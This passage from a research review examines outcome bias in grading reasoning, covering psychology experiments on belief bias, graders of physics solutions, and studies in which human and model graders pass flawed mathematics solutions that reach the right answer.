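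| | Success | Failure | Difference | d | Difference in 1988 | d in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decided | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Patient decided | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The change in design is one likely reason for the larger effects. Students in the original study often repeated their earlier ratings, and 46.4% of the pairs were ties. If every tie came from repeating a rating, the average effect in the remaining pairs would be 0.70 ÷ 0.536, or about 1.3 points, which is close to the larger difference in the replication. This estimate is probably too high, since some students must have given equal ratings because they thought the outcome made no difference.

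Other changes may have contributed. Before rating the decision, people in the replication had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, and Aiyer and colleagues note that this may have focused their attention on the outcome. The original estimates are also very imprecise. With only 20 students, the 95% confidence interval for the physician's decision runs from 0.06 to 0.99, so the effect may already have been large in the original study. Some of the increase in d comes from less varied ratings. For the physician's decision, the gap in points grew by half while d doubled.

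Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether people should take the outcome into account. Only 44 said that people definitely or probably should not. Even this group gave an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64), though the interval is wide, from 0.21 to 1.08, because the group was small. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, whereas seven of the eight students asked in 1988 thought they should not. The online participants answered after giving their ratings, so some may have been defending those ratings. But if many people sincerely think a good result deserves credit, then some raters who rate a trace higher for its right answer are following their own standards.

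Neither experiment included people who rated the decision without learning how it turned out, so we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both. This matters for traces because the flawed ones that an answer check misses all have right answers. If most of the effect came from people lowering their ratings after failure, it would be weak evidence of how raters treat those traces.

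Chance decided these outcomes, so any influence they had was a bias. This is the biggest difference from grading a trace, where the final answer follows from the steps and some influence is justified. The effect of d = 1.10 therefore doesn't show how large outcome bias is in trace ratings.

Whether to operate also depends partly on how someone weighs pain against risk, and Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure because it made the decision look difficult. Many steps in a trace are either true or false, and a rater who can check them has less need to rely on the final answer. These experiments probably apply best to overall scores and to steps whose correctness the rater can't determine.

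### Arguments with believable conclusions

Judging whether premises support a conclusion is closer to grading a reasoning trace, because both require following the reasoning. People who judge arguments this way show belief bias, which means they tend to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion and reject it when they don't, whether or not the conclusion follows from the premises.

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested this with syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, though this is well known to be true. The premises could still hold if expensive cigarettes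 were the only addictive things.

If "cigarettes" and "addictive things" are swapped in the premises, the believable conclusion follows and the unbelievable one doesn't. Evans and colleagues could therefore vary the validity and believability of conclusions independently. They told students to assume the premises were true and to accept a conclusion only if it necessarily followed. The table shows the percentage of arguments the students accepted.

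| | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who believed a conclusion accepted it equally often whether or not it followed from the premises. Losing track of the premises, which were in newspaper-style passages of about 80 words, does not seem to explain this, because a group in the second experiment that saw only the premises did not differ significantly from the others. The third experiment had stricter instructions, which said twice to answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed. Students still accepted about two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which are the ones that most resemble flawed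 traces with right answers.

Evans and colleagues also asked 48 of these students to think aloud. Students accepted the invalid but believable arguments 73% of the time when they mentioned only the conclusion, 78% when they began with the conclusion and then turned to the premises, and 54% when they worked from the premises to the conclusion. The students chose their own approach, so the difference may be partly because better reasoners preferred to start from the premises.

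### Whether belief lowers standards or harms reasoning

In the second experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance of invalid arguments by 53 percentage points and of valid arguments by 24. Many psychologists took this difference as a sign that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve.

One explanation was that people accept a conclusion they agree with and examine the premises only when they disagree. The recordings gave this little support. Students went on from the conclusion to the premises in 31% of cases when the conclusion was unbelievable and 27% when it was believable, a gap too small to explain the results. Evans and colleagues also suggested that people misunderstand "necessarily follows". All the invalid conclusions could have been true given the premises, and someone might think that was enough to accept a conclusion they already believed.

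In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged the assumption behind these explanations. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) set out the dispute in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. A lower threshold can by itself shrink the gap between acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments, for instance from 38 percentage points to 24, while sensitivity stays the same. Dube and colleagues collected confidence ratings, which allow a more careful analysis, and concluded that belief changed only the threshold.

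Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the same results could also arise if a believable conclusion makes every argument seem stronger, valid or not, while the threshold stays where it is. Acceptance rates depend only on where the threshold lies relative to people's impressions, so the standard model cannot distinguish this from a shift in the threshold. The difference matters little to someone using the resulting labels, because in both cases judges accept more invalid arguments and their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones does not change.

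Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to distinguish between the accounts. In their study, 38 students judged a mixture of believable and unbelievable arguments, 40 judged only believable ones, and 39 judged only unbelievable ones. The premises contained nonsense words, as in "No beers are krabbers", so that students could not use what they already knew to judge the premises.

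Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if believable arguments merely seemed stronger, each separate group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the groups would accept similar proportions. But the belief effect was equivalent in both designs, which favours a change of threshold. They state this conclusion in the title of the later journal version, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019). Their prediction assumes that people adjust to the arguments they see. Someone with a fixed idea of how convincing a valid argument should feel would accept believable arguments more often in either design, so the question is not quite settled.

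Trippas and colleagues, including Dube and Kellen, combined 22 studies with 993 participants. Overall sensitivity was 0.62 for believable arguments and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. The gap is larger in the second experiment from 1983, where applying the simple formula to the pooled acceptance rates gives a d′ of 0.67 for believable arguments and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. But pooling people who have different thresholds can distort these figures. The combined analysis deserves more weight because it modelled each person and each type of argument separately.

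Sensitivity differed between people in a way the average doesn't show, and this may matter for expert raters. In one of the 22 studies, 182 participants had also taken a three-question test with tempting wrong answers. For example, if 100 workers need 100 days to make 100 widgets, how long do 5 workers need to make 5? The answer is 100 days, though many people say 5. Among the 111 people who got at least one question right, sensitivity was 0.91 for believable arguments and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. Among the 71 who got none right, it was 0.55 and 0.49.

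The better reasoners were better on both kinds of argument, but they lost much of their advantage when they believed the conclusion. *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a commentary on the dispute, describes an earlier finding by Trippas that belief affects accuracy as well as the threshold when people have higher cognitive ability, the syllogisms are complex and there is no time limit. A mathematician grading a long proof without a time limit meets all three conditions. Knowing the answer may therefore mainly lower the threshold for casual raters, while experts might also become worse at finding flaws. This is a guess based on syllogisms, and only an experiment on traces could confirm it.

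Belief bias is the closest laboratory parallel to outcome bias in trace ratings, but the two differ in two ways. The experimenters made believable conclusions no more likely to follow from the premises than unbelievable ones, so believability didn't help participants judge validity. In a collection of traces, sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so a right answer is some evidence that the reasoning is sound. Participants also had to accept the premises, whereas a rater has to check both whether the model's statements are true and whether they follow from one another.

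The high acceptance rates for invalid arguments suggest mainly that raters may miss gaps and unjustified leaps. An invalid syllogism contains no false step, but its premises don't establish its conclusion. It is more like a gap in a proof, or an answer found by trying numbers until one works, than an error such as 6 × 8 = 46, which a rater can reject without checking the final answer.

Evans and colleagues also tested no neutral conclusions, so the 53-point difference for invalid arguments in their second experiment combines the effect of believing a conclusion with the effect of disbelieving one. A rater who learns that an answer is right moves from uncertainty to belief, which should affect their judgment less than moving from disbelief to belief.

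### Student solutions with the right answer

Teachers regularly grade reasoning that ends in a checkable answer. Three related papers describe a study of 43 graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh who were starting work as physics teaching assistants. The assistants graded students' solutions to a problem in which someone whirls a stone weighing 18 newtons on a string in a vertical circle of radius 65 cm, then lets go when the stone is moving straight up. Students had to find how hard the person must pull on the string as the stone passes the lowest point of the circle for it to rise to 23 m above that point. The answer is 1,292 newtons.

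Both solutions that the papers compare reach this answer. In the detailed one, the student draws a diagram, names the principles used and justifies the result, and this extra detail reveals two errors. The student misread the situation and wrongly assumed that the stone keeps a constant speed around the circle. The stone slows down as it climbs the 65 cm from the lowest point to the point of release.

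The errors cancel exactly if the student mistakenly measured the 23 m from the point of release, because the speed the student calculates there then equals the stone's true speed at the lowest point. If the student had made only the constant-speed error, the answer would have been about 1,256 newtons, and anyone comparing it with the reference answer would have known something was wrong.

The brief solution is three lines of work with no explanation. The same three lines appear in the detailed solution, so this student may have made the same mistakes. But the student could also have written those lines by correctly applying conservation of energy directly between the lowest point and the top of the flight, which gives the same answer.

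Yerushalmi, Marshman and colleagues (2016), in *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students*, had the assistants mark each solution out of 10, first as if it came from a quiz and then as if it were homework:

| | Quiz | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark, brief solution | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Average mark, detailed solution | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Assistants who marked the brief solution higher | 65% | 58% |
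| Assistants who marked the detailed solution higher | 23% | 35% |

The difference in average marks was statistically significant for the quiz but not for the homework. *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices* (Marshman, Maries and colleagues, 2016), a fuller account of the same study, gives the assistants' reasons, which help to explain the marks. For the quiz, nine of the 43 wrote that the brief solution gave enough evidence of the student's thinking, and one commented that "the student obviously knew what he was doing". Another nine wrote that the evidence was inadequate. Six made allowances for the time limit, and five liked that the solution was short.

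Some assistants saw the problem but still gave high marks. One wrote that it was impossible to know whether the student understood the process or had gone wrong in the same way as the detailed solution. This assistant took off one mark for homework and none for the quiz, because time in a quiz is limited.

Marshman and colleagues describe this as a question of who bears the burden of proof. An assistant who fills in a student's missing reasoning presumes that it was sound. Most of the assistants took marks off the detailed solution for misapplied physics, but only about 30% considered the missing explanations when they marked the brief one. They seem to have started from full marks and subtracted for visible errors. This method penalizes a student for showing faulty reasoning but lets a student who shows none keep most of the marks. A rater who looks for the first false line in a trace would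 treat the two solutions as the assistants did, because the brief one contains no false line.

The researchers found that many graders presume sound reasoning behind a right answer when they see no error. But both solutions had right answers, so the study cannot establish that the right answer persuaded the assistants to trust the brief solution. Assistants who subtract marks only for visible errors might have been nearly as generous to three unexplained lines with a wrong answer, apart from a deduction for the answer itself. To measure the effect of correctness, the researchers would have needed to give some assistants the brief solution with a wrong final number.

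The homework marks are probably the better guide to how people would grade a model's reasoning, because a rater has no reason to excuse a model for being short of time. When the assistants could no longer excuse students for that reason, the number who complained of inadequate evidence rose from 9 to 17. Teachers also have aims that people rating a model's reasoning don't share, such as encouraging a student or avoiding an argument over marks.

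Experience may weaken the preference for the brief solution. Henderson, Marshman and colleagues (2016), in *Instructional Goals and Grading Practices of Graduate Students after One Semester*, compared the assistants with 30 physics faculty members who had graded the same two solutions in an earlier study. The faculty gave the brief, unexplained solution an average of 8.0 and the detailed one 7.7; 43% preferred the brief solution and 40% the detailed one. The 18 assistants retested after a semester of teaching and training gave the brief solution a similar average, 8.3, but gave the detailed one only 6.6.

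## Experiments on people grading flawed solutions that reach the right answer

Few experiments have asked people to find flaws in written reasoning that ends in the right answer. Sun and colleagues ran the most relevant one in mathematics to compare people with model graders. Related experiments have used moral arguments, legal questions, medical cases and computer code, but most measured whether people accepted an AI system's answer, not how they rated its reasoning.

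### How Sun and colleagues made the solutions

Sun and colleagues took mathematics problems with correct worked solutions and introduced one of four flaws, keeping the right answer each time:

- Missing premise: they deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that the question no longer gives.
- Shuffled steps: they put the steps in random order, so some steps use results that only appear later.
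- Missing step: they removed a step that the solution needs.
- Circular reasoning: they had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a confident solution that asserts the answer without deriving it.

In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution with a missing step goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the 25 miles between stops without showing the subtraction of the last 15.

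Some of these flaws are debatable. Many readers would do that subtraction in their heads and see nothing wrong. In another problem, there are 60 cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution, which is full of invented jargon, is that there must be 20 trucks because 20 plus its double is 60. This does check that the answer works, so a lenient rater could defend giving the solution full marks.

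One of the two control sets paired the original problems with their correct solutions. For the other, Gemini 3 Flash wrote plausible attempts with a mistake of any kind and a wrong answer, and the researchers checked that these were wrong. The human study used only grade-school word problems, with 60 problems to solve and 60 solutions of each type to grade.

Raters gave a 3 to a solution that answered every part of the question accurately and completely, and a 2 to one with minor errors. A 1 meant significant errors in reasoning, such as logical leaps, and a 0 meant that nothing was correct or that the solution contained invented premises. Six graded examples included a shuffled solution and one with an invented premise, but none with a missing step or circular reasoning. The definition of a 3 also focuses more on answers than on reasoning, so some raters may have thought that a solution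 with the right answer but a gap in its reasoning deserved a 3. The examples described each solution as a student's attempt, so raters may have thought they were grading schoolwork.

The 195 participants were U.S. adults with at least a secondary education, recruited online. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each type. Sun and colleagues rotated four groups of problems across the four tasks and had half the participants solve first and half grade first. Participants received $10 for a session that typically took 38 minutes, plus 10 cents for each correct response. They could use calculators but not AI.

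### What the raters caught

| Task | Response counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | The right answer | 80.8% |
| Grading sound solutions | A grade of 3 | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed solutions with wrong answers | Any grade below 3 | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed solutions with right answers | Any grade below 3 | 74.5% |

People were worse at grading flawed solutions with right answers than at any other task. Fisher's exact test gave p < 0.05 for the comparison with flawed solutions that had wrong answers, and p < 0.001 for the comparison with sound solutions. The second comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the answer, because both sets had right answers and a low threshold for accepting solutions could explain the difference by itself.

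The more useful comparison is between the two flawed sets, which differed by 5.8 percentage points. Each percentage comes from about 585 grades. If the grades were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 1 to 11 points, so the true difference could be very small.

When the flaw was a missing step, raters marked down about half of the solutions, so their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between full marks and a lower grade. But they marked down only 17% of the sound solutions, so they often noticed the missing step, or at least disliked something about the solution.

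The missing steps may account for the whole difference between the flawed sets. If each of the four kinds of flaw made up a quarter of the right-answer set and raters caught half of the missing steps, they must have caught about 83% of the other three kinds, slightly more than their 80.3% on solutions with wrong answers. Gemini's plausible mistakes probably included few solutions whose only fault was an omitted step, so the gap could reflect the kind of flaw rather than whether the final answer was right.

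Raters can also mark down a solution with a wrong answer without finding the mistake, if they solve the problem themselves and get a different number. This would make the wrong-answer set easier even if a right answer never made anyone more lenient. When a premise is missing, raters usually can't work out the answer, because the altered question doesn't contain enough information. A rater who passes such a solution may simply not have compared it with the question.

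Since Sun and colleagues included no sound solutions with wrong answers, we also can't tell whether a wrong answer made people better at spotting flaws or just harsher. The gap therefore suggests outcome bias but does not isolate it. The graders were also lay people, and most of them could solve the problems. The effect might be larger on harder problems, where raters can't check every step, or smaller among experts who know what a complete solution should contain.

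### An experiment that varied both the reasoning and the verdict

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, included sound reasoning with a wrong conclusion, though their subject was morality. They showed each of 800 people one image with a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The verdict either matched or contradicted the label in an existing dataset. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws: an omitted step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

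| Reasoning | Reported an error when the verdict matched the label | Reported an error when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 4% | 27% |
| Omitted step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported fewer errors of every kind when the verdict was "correct". The difference was 17 percentage points for omitted steps and 27 for contradictions and invented details. Both differences were much larger than the gap between Sun and colleagues' flawed sets. Omitted steps were again the hardest flaw to notice.

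Averaging the three flaws and applying signal detection theory gives a threshold of −0.93 for correct verdicts and −0.05 for incorrect ones, so people were much more willing to accept reasoning of any quality when the verdict was correct. Sensitivity was 1.64 for correct verdicts and 1.12 for incorrect ones, so there is no sign that a correct verdict made people worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed. This comparison is fragile because each group had about 100 people, so the 4% represents roughly four of them. If eight had reported an error, the sensitivity for correct verdicts would have been 1.30.

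Moral verdicts have no answer key, and the participants did not see the dataset's labels, so they judged the verdicts by their own opinions. When the reasoning was flawless, their average agreement with its verdict, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.86 if the verdict matched the label and 2.54 if it did not. The experiment therefore measures the effect of agreeing with a conclusion more than the effect of knowing that it is right, so it is similar to the studies of belief bias.

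Arguments for opposite verdicts also had to use different reasoning. Two annotators checked that the unflawed arguments had none of the three flaws, but an argument for a verdict most people reject may still rest on a premise they have good reason to doubt. Some of the 27% who reported an error in unflawed reasoning may have meant such a premise. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants treated their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error.

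### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To isolate the effect of a right answer, researchers could cut off the last lines of sound and flawed traces, so that every rater sees the same steps. They would then tell a random third of raters that the final answer was right, another third that it was wrong, and the rest nothing. The problems should be easy enough to follow but too hard to solve quickly, so that raters who are told nothing don't work out the answer.

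Raters would each give an overall grade and mark the first error, to separate credit for the final answer from a change in how they judge the steps. Comparing the other groups with the one told nothing about whether the answer was correct would show whether right answers make people more lenient, wrong answers make them harsher, or both.

Such a study would need about 810 independent grades in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 80.3% and 74.5%. Sound and flawed traces in three conditions make six groups, so the study would need nearly 4,900 grades, or 540 people grading nine traces each. It would be hard to recruit that many specialists who can follow research-level mathematics, but far fewer would be enough if the effect were as large as the one Park and colleagues found.

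### Checking an answer that people have already seen

A known answer can also affect how people look for errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this in people checking a model's answers in subjects they did not know well. They began with transcripts from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than people or models alone. Recchia and colleagues suspected that many participants had simply answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer otherwise.

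On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they did not, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This pattern did not appear for questions about long stories that participants had no time to read, whose answers they could rarely have known themselves. These results fit the proposed strategy, but hard questions might also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes.

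A rater could use the same strategy on a reasoning trace. They would solve the problem if they could, pass any trace whose answer matches theirs, and trust the model when the problem is too hard. Like an answer check, this strategy would miss every flawed trace with a right answer.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received suggestions from the model about what to look up.

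The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants ended up 74% accurate without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. After doing their own research, they were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so they had not entirely ignored the evidence. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model.

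Participants became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing research, which suggests that they took a failure to find objections as stronger evidence than it was. Searching for objections and finding none is a good reason to become more confident in an answer. But if people judge correctly how likely they would be to find an objection, research should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers, measured in log odds. The model was wrong on only 12 questions, though, and the online material about those may have been unusually misleading.

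These participants were judging answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how people rate reasoning, but it suggests one way outcome bias could arise in trace ratings. A rater who has seen the reference answer may look for reasons the steps work and stop after finding some. The reference answer also carries more authority than a model that is right three times in four.

### When the reasoning changes belief in the answer

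Reasoning can also influence how people judge an answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to the radio in private. Each answer came with a model's argument for it, against it, or both. They compared these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments.

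Arguments for an answer raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on the other, but lowered the average rating of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious made people doubt it. Arguments against right answers had the largest effect, lowering ratings by 1.39 and 1.08 points. People could answer these questions from common sense, so raters who don't know the answer to a technical problem may be at least as easy to sway.

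In answer-blind rating, a persuasive trace may convince raters that its answer is right, which may lead them to rate the steps more favourably. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides some relevant evidence. High-school graduates received mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. One of the five groups of 25 participants also saw the model's full reasoning trace. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and whether the explanation helped them understand how the model had reached it.

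The percentages reported by Palod and colleagues imply that people called a trace helpful 76% of the time when they thought the answer was right and 21% of the time when they thought it was wrong. Whether the answer was actually right mattered much less. People called 62% of traces with right answers helpful, and 51% of traces with wrong answers. Believing the answer may have made people like the reasoning, or the reverse. Either way, the result suggests that researchers should record what answer-blind raters think the answer is, because raters form a belief even when the answer is withheld.

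Palod and colleagues found that people who saw the trace accepted 75% of right answers, compared with 60% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 54% of wrong answers. These figures don't quite support their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. However, each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on wrong answers.

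In the 2026 study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants reported using an AI system's explanations 55.5% of the time when its prediction was correct and 48.1% when it was wrong. The explanations for correct predictions may have been better, so the correctness of the prediction itself didn't necessarily cause the difference.

### Clinicians and programmers

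In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 patients each, some with help from GPT-4. One group saw the model's five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each. When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists in this group gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong.

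Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the correctness of explanations had only a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the model. But they did not assign correct and incorrect explanations at random, so one group of cases may have been harder than the other. They also recorded the radiologists' diagnoses, not their opinions of the explanations. A radiologist could notice a bad explanation and still agree with the model's diagnosis for other reasons.

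In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians judged whether the sources a model cited supported its answer. When their own answer had been wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% otherwise. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time if they thought at least one source supported the model's, and 92% otherwise. The apparent support may have persuaded them, but physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been more likely to say a source supported it.

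*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions, short statements in code that check whether a function's output is right. The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. Inaccurate comments reduced accuracy compared with accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than having no comment.

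The programmers also rated correct assertions as more complete. An outcome effect could explain this, but nobody told them which assertions were correct, and the correct ones may have covered more of what the function does. To separate these explanations, Kaufman and colleagues would have needed to vary what people knew about the same assertion. Research on code review has a similar gap. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that fuller explanations increased trust among 34 participants, and called for a larger experiment that varies both the explanation and whether the recommendation is correct.

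## Experiments on model graders

Model graders increasingly replace or assist human raters. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) describe them as scalable surrogates for human evaluation in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, so an outcome effect in their grades matters in its own right. Researchers can also run experiments on models that they can rarely run on people. They can have a model grade the same trace many times with no memory of its earlier grades, and they can change how it processes the final answer without changing anything else.

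Results from model graders may not apply to people. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models judged the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when they were labeled as written by a human and 2.40 when they had no label. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. Models can presumably also have biases that people lack.

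### Models that solve problems but miss flaws

Sun and colleagues gave nine models the same grading instructions as their human participants, and a larger set of 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers, which included competition problems. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. Every model also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse when flawed solutions had right answers:

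| Model | Flawed solutions with right answers that it marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

A model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have recognised its style. To check this, Sun and colleagues made 240 new wrong-answer solutions that imitated the style of the original correct ones. Five of the model graders still marked down between 89% and 99.6% of them.

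The models caught most of the circular arguments, but many had trouble with shuffled steps and all did poorly with missing steps, which were also the hardest flaw for people. In the cycling problem, DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution never mentioned the last 15 miles, but concluded that the student must have used them "internally" and gave full marks. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to the circular solution about cars and trucks, and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

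*LogicGraph* (2026) describes the same pattern in formal logic. One solution drew a conclusion from two facts but omitted the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, while the model graders accepted it. The physics teaching assistants similarly presumed that a student's unexplained lines were sound.

These detection rates don't establish an outcome effect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) argues that overlooking a fallacy is an error caused by limited ability, and that a grader is biased only if its verdict changes with something irrelevant while the quality of the work stays the same. A model that can't detect a missing step would pass the solution whether its final answer was right or wrong. The solutions with wrong answers also had different flaws from those with correct answers, as in the human experiment.

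### Replacing the internal signal of a right answer

Sun and colleagues tested four models whose internal workings can be inspected. They took flawed solutions that each model had passed and changed only the final answer, adding one to it so that, for example, 20 became 21. This change to the text made the models reverse between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts.

They then changed only the model's internal representation of the answer, not the text. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The researchers ran the model on the solution with the wrong answer and saved the activations at the position of the answer. They then ran it on the original solution, replaced the activations at that position with the saved ones, and had the model generate its verdict. The table shows how often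 this changed the verdict from pass to fail.

| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Replacing the activations in every layer is nearly the same as changing the text, so similar results are expected. The last column, which reports replacements in a single layer, is more informative. For each model, Sun and colleagues chose the layer whose activations best predicted whether the reasoning was sound. Replacing the answer's activations in that layer alone still reversed many verdicts.

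The right answer clearly helped these solutions pass. But a grader should reject any solution with a wrong answer, so a reversed verdict doesn't mean that the model found the flaw. In one case, GPT-oss-20B passed an empty argument about an algebra problem, then failed the same argument after the change because the answer contained 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵. Reversal rates were also similar for all four kinds of flaw, as one would expect if the models were reacting to the wrong number. Repeating the procedure on sound solutions would show how many reversals the wrong number causes by itself.

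Other evidence suggests that limited ability is only part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a solution was sound. GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of the solutions with shuffled steps, but the classifier identified 84.0% of them from the model's activations. The activations therefore contained information about the shuffling that the verdicts did not reflect, although the classifier may have picked up a superficial sign of it. For solutions with missing premises, the figures were 68.2% and 66.4%, so the model probably failed to detect the flaw in the ones it accepted.

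Process reward models also appear vulnerable, even though they score each step. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text. The four caught between 69.5% and 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of those with right answers. They caught between 18% and 49% of the missing steps.

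Sun and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is that a process reward model may give too little weight to earlier steps, and so fail to detect when a step is true by itself but does not follow from them. The second is automatic labelling of the kind Math-Shepherd uses. When a strong model continues from a flawed step, it can repair the gap and still reach the right answer, so the step receives a good label.

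### Giving graders the reference answer

Yeadon and colleagues studied errors that models had made unprompted, in the 237 physics traces described earlier. Eight models, from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, had to decide whether each trace contained a false step and, if so, which came first. They did this under several conditions:

- Blind: the grader saw the problem and the whole trace, but no reference answer.
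- Unverified: the grader also saw the reference answer, with a warning that it might be wrong.
- Certified: the prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct, and warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.
- Revealed: the grader saw its own blind verdict again, then the certified answer, and could revise its verdict. In a control condition, it could revise without seeing the answer.
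- Step by step: the grader saw one step at a time, with no reference answer and none of the later steps.

Yeadon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces that a grader flags and the share of sound traces that it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5. They also recorded how often graders flagged a flawed trace and correctly named the flawed step.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | Flawed traces with the first error correctly located |
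|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.614 | 19.6% |
| Blind | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Revealed | 0.783 | 41.8% |

The graders score much higher with certified answers, but this may not mean they check the reasoning better. A program that read no steps and flagged every trace whose answer differed from the reference answer would score 0.888. It would catch all 83 flawed traces with wrong answers and none of the 24 with right answers.

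The improvement in detection came from the traces with wrong answers, which such a program would catch. Graders flagged 29.9 percentage points more of these traces when they had a certified answer. Qwen3-32B, which was close to guessing when blind, flagged 96.2% of them, almost as many as Claude Fable 5. For flawed traces with right answers, the share that graders flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% interval from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0). The study therefore doesn't establish that certification makes graders miss more of these errors, but a benefit like the one for wrong answers is very unlikely.

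When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at traces with right answers, certification barely changed graders' balanced accuracy, which went from 0.586 to 0.597. It raised the share of sound traces that graders passed from 65.5% to 75.7%. These results imply that the share of flawed traces that graders passed also rose, from about 48% to 56%. In signal detection terms, the threshold fell and sensitivity stayed roughly the same, as in the combined analysis of belief bias studies.

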